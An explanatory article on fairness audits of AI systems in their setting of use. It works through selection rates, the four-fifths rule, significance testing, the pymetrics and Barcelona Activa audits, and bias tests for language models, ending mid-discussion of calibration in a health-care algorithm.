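# Fairness audits of AI systems in their setting of use, carried out with vendors, customers, advocates and researchers

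## What a fairness audit measures and who takes part

A fairness audit examines whether an AI system treats groups of people unequally. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, sets credit limits, recognises faces and estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. Most of this work is statistical. The auditor runs the system on many cases, or collects its past results, and compares the figures for men and women or for Black and white people. Some audits also study the system in one organisation that uses it, and involve the company that sells it, the people it assesses and groups that represent those people.

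*Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026), a handbook by eleven specialists, defines an AI audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. Diakopoulos (2026) uses this general definition in *Auditing AI Behavior*. In a fairness audit, the standard is equal treatment of groups, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what equal treatment means.

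### A hiring tool in numbers

Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for jobs in its shops, 240 from men and 160 from women. It uses software that scores each CV and passes the higher scorers to a recruiter. The software passes 120 of the men and 60 of the women.

A technical audit evaluates such a system by running statistical tests on its inputs and outputs, using measures that experts set. It usually starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's members who get the favourable outcome. Here the rate is 120/240, or 50%, for men and 60/160, or 37.5%, for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so for women it is 37.5/50 = 0.75.

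The usual American standard for that number is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work, adopted with other agencies in 1978. In the codified text, the EEOC (2024) generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantial disadvantage to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. The retailer's software fails this test, but the retailer may not have broken the law, because an employer can defend a procedure by validating it, which means showing that it measures something the job requires.

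The ratio does not reflect how many people applied, so auditors also test for statistical significance by calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the software favoured neither sex. Across both groups, 180 of 400 applicants passed, a rate of 0.45. The standard error of the gap, its typical size under pure chance, is √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/240 + 1/160)), or about 0.051. The actual gap of 0.125 is about 2.5 times the standard error. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time, well under the conventional 5% limit.

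If the retailer were a tenth of its size, 12 of 24 men and 6 of 16 women would pass. The impact ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce a gap this large more than four times in ten, so the auditor could conclude very little. At a very large employer, the ratio can look acceptable even when chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. For example, if 50% of 24,000 men and 45% of 16,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap is nearly ten standard errors wide.

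Under the EEOC text, differences small enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule may still amount to adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger differences may not if they are based on small numbers. When the numbers are too small, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. A small shop has no results from elsewhere, but the company that sold it the software probably does.

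On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2-1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The agency had earlier planned for the change to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Before the vote, the proposal went to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, and the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. Rescission does not change the statute. As the National Law Review explains, a plaintiff can still show that a selection procedure has a disparate impact (another name for adverse impact), and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related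 and consistent with business necessity. The impact ratio is also used outside federal law, for instance in New York City's audit law for hiring tools.

Selection rates leave out whether the software was right about anyone. To judge that, the auditor needs to know which applicants could in fact do the job, and can then sort all 400 into a two-by-two table:

| | Can do the job | Cannot do the job | Total |
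|---|---|---|---|
| Software passes | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Software rejects | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the sought trait whom the software picks out (140/200, or 70%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom it picks out (40/200, or 20%). Precision is the share of people it picks out who have the trait (140/180, or about 78%).

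A fairness audit calculates these measures separately for each group. Suppose half the men and half the women can do the job, and the software passes 92 of the 120 capable men but only 48 of the 80 capable women. The true positive rate is then 77% for men and 60% for women, so the software is more likely to reject a capable woman than a capable man. Precision is slightly higher for women, since 80% of the 60 women who pass can do the job, compared with 77% of the men who pass. A vendor could correctly cite precision, and a rejected applicant could correctly cite the true positive rate. Statistics can't establish which measure they should use.

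How an error affects people depends on the system. A false positive in hiring favours an applicant who lacks the qualities sought, whereas one in software that looks for benefit fraud puts an honest claimant under investigation.

Filling in the table also requires knowledge that employers seldom have. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that measuring accuracy in hiring would require researchers to know how well an applicant would have done in the job. Nobody finds this out for the 220 people the software rejects. This is one reason audits of hiring tools so often measure only selection rates, which can be calculated without knowing how applicants would have performed.

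### Vendors, customers and the people they judge

The vendor builds and sells the system. Its engineers know what data the software was trained on and which versions they tried and dropped, and they may see pass rates across many buyers. A clean audit helps the vendor sell the product, but a bad one can drive buyers away and provide evidence for people who want to sue. Whatever the result, the vendor may have to show trade secrets to outsiders.

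The customer, in this case the retailer, buys the system and uses it on people; EU law calls it the deployer. Its staff know what the work involves, where they set the pass mark and whether recruiters ever open the rejected pile, but they may not know how the system produces the score. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. The employer must still defend the procedure in court. The National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep analysing their workforce data, but to do it through lawyers and under attorney-client privilege, because the other side can otherwise obtain a candid self-assessment. That is sound advice for an employer, but it conflicts with an audit whose findings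 others can read.

A decision subject is a person whom the system scores, ranks or flags, such as a job applicant. Applicants know things about themselves that no CV field records, like the reason for a gap in employment or a disability that made an online test harder. Each applicant normally sees only their own result, so they cannot calculate a selection rate. Applicants have the most to lose from a bad system, and an audit takes up their time and may make them worry about their next application to the same firm.

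Advocates are the unions, charities, civil rights bodies and individuals who speak for decision subjects. A union that hears from two hundred rejected applicants can see a pattern that no single applicant could. Joining an audit may help the union win changes for its members, but it also risks lending its reputation to an audit that changes nothing. Outside researchers bring methods and, ideally, have little stake in the outcome. They want findings they can publish, and when the data belong to the vendor, they need the vendor's cooperation to get them. People who build, sell, use or are affected by a system are usually called stakeholders.

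### Who does the auditing

A vendor that audits its own product has the access it needs, but independence is a problem. According to Diakopoulos, the value of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the auditing unit has. If the product team checks its own work, he prefers to call the result an "evaluation" or an "assurance" exercise rather than an audit.

A vendor or customer can instead hire an outsider, as the interview-software company HireVue did with the consultancy ORCAA. The contract gives the consultant inside access, and the consultant has a reputation to protect. But the audited party pays for the work, and the contract may also give it some control over the audit's scope and what is published. Hired and independent auditors are both called "external", so the term doesn't show whether the audited party can block publication.

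An independent outsider, such as a newspaper, a university group or a civil rights organisation, chooses its own questions and decides what to publish. The news organisation ProPublica worked this way when it examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and combined statistical analysis with the stories of people who had been scored. But outsiders have limited access to the system. The minimum Diakopoulos describes is black-box access, which lets the auditor enter cases and observe the results. White-box access adds the model's parameters, training procedure and source code, and further material such as the training data can widen what an audit covers. Before a system goes into use, outsiders can test it only if someone invites them or a law requires the company to give them access. They may also need access from several firms, because a customer's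 product may run on another developer's model.

An audit only produces information, whoever does it. A regulator, a court, a buyer or an angry public has to understand that information and act on it. Diakopoulos adds that the harder an audit's methods are to criticize, the harder it is for the company to dispute what the findings mean.

### Setting and participation

A contextual audit examines a system in one specific use, including the people and procedures around it. At the retailer, it would cover the CV software, the pass mark, the recruiter who reads the scores and the interviews that follow. The 1978 guidelines offer some precedent for this wider view. Under them, the EEOC first looks at the result of the whole selection process for a job. The agencies normally expect an employer to examine each component, such as CV software, only if the overall result shows adverse impact.

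In a participatory audit, people other than the auditors help decide what to examine, do some of the examining or judge the findings. They could include vendors, buyers, applicants and unions. Writers on AI fairness often recommend both participation and examining a system in its setting of use, but an audit can include either without the other.

Research on judges shows that a system can be studied in its setting of use without the participation of the people it affects. Vecchione and colleagues cite work by Stevenson and Doleac on how judges respond to risk scores when sentencing. The judges followed the scores' recommendations inconsistently, which may have reintroduced bias and skewed outcomes further by race and age. Testing the scoring formula alone could not have revealed this, but the researchers didn't need defendants to help design the study to find it.

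Many users took part in testing Twitter's image cropping, but nobody studied the procedures of any particular organisation. In 2020 a student posted pictures to show that the video service Zoom kept erasing a Black colleague's head when he used a virtual background. Twitter's software cropped the previews of those pictures so that they repeatedly showed only the white face. Other users posted their own sets of images and got similar results. Twitter had already run an internal bias audit on the cropping system, but after the users' tests it announced that it would look again and give people more control over previews. The users chose the cases and ran the tests themselves, using the method of a technical audit, varying the input and watching the output.

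The two ideas therefore need separate evidence. The research on judges supports the claim that setting matters, but it gives no evidence on whether defendants should have a say. The cropping episode suggests that outsiders notice things a company's own testers miss, but it is a single case, and better internal testing might have found the same fault.

### From community surveys to audits of algorithms

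Participation is the older of the two ideas. Vecchione and colleagues, drawing on a historical overview by Cherry and Bendick, trace the audit study to American activism of the 1940s and 1950s. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights and civic groups had to rely on persuasion, so they needed facts about how common discrimination was. In a community self-survey, residents organised the study and did the interviewing, with training and support from researchers. Some groups later discussed the results with the organisations they had examined. A 1951 manual explained why residents should do the work: "Knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge."

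After civil rights laws took effect, audits became a tool for enforcing them. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large studies of how sellers and landlords treated Black people looking for homes. Community groups and local researchers carried out the studies, using testers who went through the actual process of seeking housing. In such audits, researchers match the testers as closely as they can on everything except race, so that a difference in treatment points to race as the cause. The housing studies found discrimination across the country and influenced federal policy.

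These partnerships were expensive and did little for an academic career. Journals also came to expect more rigorous statistics, and researchers could not rule out unnoticed differences in manner between two live testers, however carefully they matched them. Many researchers moved to the correspondence test, which a handful of them could run without an organisation of volunteers. They send fictitious applications that are alike except for a signal of race or sex, usually the name. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four CVs in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, and applicants with Black-sounding names heard back less often.

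As audits became more controlled, they also became narrower. Quillian and colleagues reviewed more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring and found only 13 that followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the invitation to interview, although substantial further discrimination happens after it. Many newer studies also send the Black and the white application to different employers. This gives a good average for a labour market but doesn't show which employers discriminate, a result Cherry and Bendick call "villainy without villains". An average is of little use to local people who want a particular landlord to change.

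In *Auditing AI*, Aidinoff and colleagues say that members of their group coined the term "algorithm audit" in 2014. Researchers have since applied it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. The results of audits for discrimination need to be read differently from those of a correspondence test, which looks for disparate treatment, where a decision-maker treats two otherwise identical people differently because of race or sex. Much hiring software never receives race or sex as an input, so most auditors look for disparate impact instead. They compare how groups of real applicants fare, and those applicants differ in more than race or sex.

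A gap between men and women may reflect differences in experience or qualifications, which raises the question of whether those are fair criteria for selection. Removing sex from the inputs does not ensure fairness, since other details can indicate it. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down CVs with phrases like "women's chess club captain".

Algorithm audits usually concern one identifiable system, so they can again point to a specific wrongdoer. They have also brought the public back in, to a limited extent. Some researchers write programs that pose as users, which requires no community, while others recruit volunteers who donate records of what a platform showed them. Some audits start with no researcher involved. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they had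 access to the same assets. Many others reported the same, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation, which eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing. The complaints had no systematic sample and no controls, so they could raise the suspicion but not test it. Vecchione and colleagues suggest that in such cases researchers use the public's reports to decide where to look, then probe those places systematically.

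## What tests miss when they ignore where a system is used

When judges follow risk scores inconsistently, as in the research described earlier, a test of the score alone can miss the resulting bias. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue from such cases that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that software is only one part of such a system. They therefore consider it a category error to call software fair by itself.

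### Five abstraction traps

In computer science, abstraction means describing a component only by its inputs and outputs. It lets engineers reuse code and manage large systems. Selbst and colleagues identify five "traps", or ways abstraction misleads people who try to build fair software.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes the framing trap, which is the failure to model the whole system that ought to be fair. Its example is a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. The score's maker may guarantee that racial disparities stay below some limit if courts use certain thresholds. But judges decide who goes home, and the guarantee depends on their following the score. Suppose the score recommends release for 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants. If judges reject three in ten of these recommendations for Black defendants and one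 in ten for white defendants, and detain everyone else, they release 42% of Black defendants and 54% of white defendants. The impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.78, although the score has not changed.

Programmers value code that works anywhere, and the portability trap is to expect the same of a fairness fix. Selbst and colleagues compare this to French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, a case that the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. Likewise, a score adjusted to be fair in one court may be unfair in another, where people have different concerns about fairness.

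The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. For example, an employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law. If the employer fires her for a lawful reason instead, the outcome is the same, so a measure that uses only outcomes gives the same result in both cases.

A new tool also changes the habits and priorities of the people around it, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. A risk score used at sentencing estimates whether someone will offend again. That bears on only one of the purposes of punishment, which also include rehabilitation and deterrence. Judges who see a score for only that purpose may gradually give it more weight.

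The solutionism trap is the assumption that a solution must involve technology. A court that wants more defendants to attend their hearings can buy a better prediction of who won't. Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing a hearing is often a sign of poverty. If it is, paying defendants' fares might improve attendance more than better predictions would, and a fairness test of the predictions would not reveal that.

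This conceptual argument shows that such errors can happen, but gives little idea of how common or large they are. It also doesn't settle how much of a system's surroundings an auditor must consider. Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element. Researchers can check the argument's prediction that a system may pass its tests in isolation and still produce unequal results in use.

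### The pymetrics audit

The company pymetrics sold employers a screening service in which applicants played a dozen or more short computer games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's high performers, usually 50 to 100 people, from a sample of other players. It then recommended applicants who played like the high performers.

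pymetrics said that every model it released met the four-fifths rule. It tested each one beforehand on what it called a bias group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race, with equal proportions from each protected group. If a model failed, data scientists retrained or abandoned it.

In 2020 computer scientists at Northeastern University examined this claim. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published the results the following year. They call the exercise a cooperative audit, because outsiders carried it out with access that normally only insiders have. They asked five questions:

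- Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly, and for all seven groups that the EEOC defines?
- Do the models use race or sex as inputs?
- Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying corrupt data?
- Could a careless or malicious employee release one?
- Do the company's methods of cleaning data distort the test?

The auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff, read internal manuals and received eight notebooks, files that combine code with notes and results. One was a blank template and seven came from finished client projects. pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random from the previous six months, and another because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The auditors examined the code for all seven models but could run full tests on only one, because only that model's notebook came with the data behind it. They gave that notebook most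 of their attention.

pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university, which received all the money before the auditors delivered any findings. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned. They put the contract and budget online, and kept the right to publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix the problem. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, though a note in it says that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

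pymetrics passed. The code calculated the ratio correctly and kept race and sex out of the training data. The auditors supplied manipulated employee data and could not produce a biased model that escaped the checks. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged reasonable protection. They also found that some groups had more missing game data than others. pymetrics filled such gaps with the median of all players, and when the auditors tried other methods, the model still passed.

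The scope of the audit limits what this result means. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations such as Black men or Asian women. They did not assess whether the games predict performance at work, which they considered beyond their expertise, or examine the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants. They established that the company's process reliably made models pass on a reference population, but the people who apply for a particular job may differ from that population, as Wilson and colleagues point out.

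### The same company's results, job by job

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The company pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, the company could remove confidential information from a draft but could not block or change the findings. The records end with the software's recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, more than people could read.

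Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate divided by the white rate is 0.90. The study's own aggregate ratio, which averages over positions, is 0.84. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule. In an earlier analysis, pymetrics researchers also found nothing of concern in the totals.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that totals are the wrong thing to test. The federal guidelines were written to identify an employer that discriminates in filling a job, but a vendor's total mixes many jobs at many employers. To see what this mixing can hide, suppose 100 people from group W and 100 from group B apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job.

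| | Group W selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 114 of 200 | 0.95 | 0.6 |

In finance, the ratio is below 0.8 and z is above 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level, so that job shows adverse impact against group B. The combined figures look almost perfect because group B does well at the warehouse, but that doesn't help group B applicants for the finance job.

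The more jobs an auditor tests separately, the more false alarms chance will produce. Bommasani and colleagues could test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. If all 772 were fair, about 39 of them (5%) would still show a significant gap in one direction or the other. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. The limit for the test in place k is 0.05 × k/772, or about 0.00006 for the first test and 0.0065 for the hundredth. The auditor finds the last test whose p-value is within its limit, and counts that test and all those ranked before it as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of these significant results are false alarms.

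The correction is strict. The finance job in the example has a p-value of about 0.011, and in a batch of 772 tests it would remain significant only if roughly 170 tests did in all.

Before correction, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 82 (10.6%) still did afterwards. For Asian applicants, the share fell from 8.5% to 5.3% of 883 positions. For Hispanic and white applicants, less than 1% of positions still showed adverse impact after correction. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black candidates, about a quarter of all their applications. The share is that large partly because a gap reaches statistical significance more easily at a position with many applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of them.

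These figures do not contradict the earlier audit. Wilson and colleagues checked that the company's process made models pass on the bias group, while Bommasani and colleagues counted who passed among actual applicants. The later study also covers hundreds of models the auditors never saw. Together, the studies are fairly direct evidence for the portability trap, because a fairness guarantee that held for a reference population failed for a substantial minority of actual jobs.

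The later study can't show what caused the gaps. It has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the work, and it can't show whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. Race data were also missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make their figures too low, because some affected applicants aren't counted and some positions have too few people to test.

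An audit of any single employer would miss one harm they found, which is that the software rejected some applicants from every position they applied for. Among people who applied to four positions, it rejected 10% from all four. If the rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Several employers sometimes used the same model, and the different models drew on the same stored game results, so an applicant who did badly once tended to do badly again. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that had sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, they found no such pattern. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) extends the concern to language models, reporting that their correlated biases lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring. The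 setting of an audit therefore sometimes has to include the labour market as well as the workplace.

### Barcelona's employment service

Bommasani and colleagues could see what the software recommended but not what people did with it. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed candidates through a hiring process in which people make many of the decisions. Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, runs a service that finds candidates for employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, an outside vendor's platform. The audit divides the process into seven stages.

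| Stage | What happens | Gap in oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends the requirements, hours and pay | The agency has no set procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | Nobody reviews or compares analysts' decisions |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms | The agency keeps no record of the terms |
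| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | The vendor keeps its method secret, and the agency does not record which filters analysts use |
| 5. Results | The analyst receives the matching profiles | Nobody knows who is missing from them |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst chooses whom to put forward | The agency has no written criteria and records no reasons |
| 7. Handover | The employer interviews and decides | The agency does not systematically collect the outcomes |

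The data cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only these totals would have concluded that the system was fair. The shortlisting rates vary much more when split by salary and type of contract. The ratio in this table is the women's rate divided by the men's.

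| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for the better jobs. Analysts also matched women with vacancies that paid an average of €1,147 a year less than men's, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. People over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the data. The audit could not establish whether the service had failed to reach them, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them when preparing the data.

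Galdón-Clavell presents the contrast between the totals and the breakdowns as the central result. The two are not quite comparable, because the near-equal totals concern hiring and most of the gaps concern shortlisting. Women's overall shortlisting rate was well below men's in 2017, so an ordinary statistical test of shortlisting would have found a gap that year. But knowing which stage to test requires a map of the process, which is a good reason to study the setting. The hiring totals are also a weak benchmark, because the agency's records of employers' decisions are patchy.

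In 2017 men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points above women's, and by 2022 the difference was under 1.3 points. Overall rates halved over the same period, from about 18% to about 9%, which would shrink the gap in points even if nothing became fairer. But the ratio of women's rate to men's also seems to have improved, from roughly 0.7 to just under 0.9 if there were about as many men as women in both years. The audit found no record of a deliberate intervention or a retrained model that would explain the change. An audit that looked at only one of these years would have missed it.

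The vendor did not tell Barcelona Activa or the auditors how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates, how it weights different signals, or whether the company had ever tested the platform for fairness, so the agency was responsible for a process whose central step it could not inspect. The platform also lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency doesn't log the filters, so nobody can find out whether analysts used them.

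The data contain nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so part of the gap in better-paid work could reflect differences an employer may lawfully consider. Sex is missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. The same candidate can appear in many pairings, so the reported p-values probably overstate how certain the results are. Galdón-Clavell also says the audit can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. The audit therefore shows that the process as a whole produced unequal results, but not which part to fix.

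### Bias tests for language models

The same large language model can write a story, summarise a CV or answer a customer's question. Developers have often tested for bias with short, artificial prompts that resemble none of these tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such tests predict bias in more realistic tasks.

Their standard test gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities it assigns to male and female words as the next word. They used 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the realistic tasks, they asked models to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary customers in that job, and reading exercises for people learning English. They then checked whether the main character was male or female. For each task, they calculated how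 far the model was from an even split, how far it leaned towards men overall, and how closely it followed occupational stereotypes.

On average, the standard test's ranking of models had little relation to their ranking on the realistic tasks. Across three measures and three tasks, the nine rank correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The realistic tasks did not predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still produce lopsided customer profiles.

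This evidence is suggestive but limited. Lum and colleagues could not run the standard test on two of the nine models because their providers did not reveal word probabilities, which left seven models from two families, Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. They also report that, in nine comparisons, the model that looked least biased on the standard test was never the least biased in a realistic task, but chance alone would produce that result about a quarter of the time. The models are now several generations old, and the study covers only gender and occupation. It gives good reason not to assume that a standard score carries over to a new use, but it doesn't show that scores never do.

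Newer work is mixed. A test has to signal a person's group somehow, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals lead to inconsistent conclusions, so the results of even a test designed for one use may depend on how its designers wrote the prompts. However, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports discrimination that persists after a user has given a model its instructions. If a model's biases generally carry over from one task to another, a general test is more informative. Some researchers have moved the tests closer to actual use. *AgentFairBench* (2026), for example, looks for discrimination in what AI agents do as well as in what they write.

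### The case for general tests

Contextual audits take a lot of work to repeat. pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020, and nobody could have studied the analysts, managers and procedures at every one. A test of the shared code applies to every client that uses the standard version. It can also run before the software has rejected anyone, whereas Bommasani and colleagues could count adverse impact only after thousands of people had received a "do not recommend". Wilson and colleagues also established some facts that can't be learned from the outcomes, such as that race and sex were not inputs.

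A buyer choosing between products also needs comparable results. If one vendor reports shortlisting by salary band and another reports recommendations by occupation, the buyer can't tell which product is fairer. Running the same test on the same data allows that comparison, even if it predicts the buyer's own results imperfectly. Lum and colleagues say that the standard tests remain useful, and that their own realistic tasks are research tools that nobody has validated for practical decisions.

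The hardest problem for contextual audits is sample size. If a system passes 50% of one group and 40% of another, it is exactly on the four-fifths line. With equal groups, an auditor needs about 190 people in each for that gap to count as significant, and about twice as many for an 80% chance of detecting it. Many jobs never attract that many applicants from a minority group. Even with four million applications, Bommasani and colleagues had to leave 974 of the 1,746 positions out of their analysis for Black applicants, because fewer than 30 people had reported their race. The Barcelona data included only 285 records of people who identified as non-binary or other. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard measures often flag small combined groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, because of what is essentially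 noise. He proposes calculating the smallest gap detectable in a group of a given size, so that auditors can say when they have too little data to decide.

Splitting the data more finely also gives an auditor more chances to find a gap. The Barcelona audit looked at sector, salary, contract, education, age and origin, and some of those breakdowns would show gaps in almost any organisation. This is less of a problem for a general test with a measure fixed in advance. New York's audit law for hiring tools lets several employers pool their data, and the official example appears to merge positions too. This keeps the numbers large but has the drawback that Bommasani and colleagues describe.

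A vendor can run the general tests on every version of its product and pool data from employers that have too little of their own, while auditors examine in detail the uses where the most people could lose a job. If the product passes the general tests, a customer knows that it has no obvious fault, but not how well it will work with the customer's own applicants.

### What these studies say about participation

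These studies support auditing AI systems where they are used, but they do not test the effect of involving vendors, customers, advocates and researchers. The support is strongest for measuring results separately in each use. It is weaker for studying the surrounding procedures, because Galdón-Clavell mapped them in detail but could not show which ones caused the gaps.

Vendors and customers took part by giving access. pymetrics supplied code for one study and data for both, and Barcelona Activa cooperated throughout its audit. But none of the studies describes a role for job applicants or their advocates in choosing the questions or judging the results, and none compares audits with and without such a role. Job seekers over 55 in Barcelona, for example, could have said whether they had ever registered with the service, which might have settled whether it had failed to reach them or had lost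 them from its records.

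## Choosing the use case, the participants and the terms of access

Before an audit begins, the parties settle what the auditors will examine, whose views they will seek and what they may publish. The Barcelona auditors, for example, could have asked job seekers over 55 about the gap in the records only if someone had planned for it. In hiring, the software's developer often sets the list of concerns in advance, according to *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022). Auditors then have little chance of finding a fault the developer did not list.

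### One tool or the whole procedure

Employers usually use more than one hiring tool. One may decide who sees the job advertisement, another reads the CVs, and a third scores a personality test. Each tool receives only the people the earlier ones let through, so the whole procedure can be unfair even if one of its tools is fair.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women near the retailer would suit a job in its shops. An advertising tool brings in applications from 300 of the men and 150 of the women, and the CV software passes 40% of the applicants in each group. An audit of the CV software alone finds an impact ratio of 1. But 120 men and 60 women get through both stages, so the impact ratio for the two tools combined is 0.5.

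Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury recommend auditing one tool at a time while recording its place in the sequence and which tools feed it. This costs less than auditing every tool, and the retailer at least learns that the 450 applicants were already a skewed group. To learn why, the auditor also needs permission to examine the advertising tool, which may belong to a different vendor.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model and distinguished three places where faults can arise between parts that work well separately. Data may reach a model in the wrong format. Doctors may use a sound recommendation badly when deciding which patients to see first. Faults can also arise where one AI system feeds another, as when a language model summarises patients' records for a separate program that predicts their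 risk. Auditors rarely look in these places. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% the full system.

If the audit covers one use case, the parties must also choose which one. A vendor with hundreds of customers could offer the one whose results look best. pymetrics reduced that risk by picking most of the audited projects at random. An auditor could also start with the use case where a wrong decision would harm people most, but would then learn less about the vendor's ordinary customers.

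### When the objective is open to question

Auditors can examine the whole procedure and still accept the system's purpose as given. American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used, with records from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

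The tool's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted the cost of patients' care. Several ordinary fairness tests would have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 18% of those in the programme, so their selection rate was roughly 1.6 times that of white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, white patients would have appeared to be at a disadvantage.

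Calibration is another common test. A score R is calibrated across race for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

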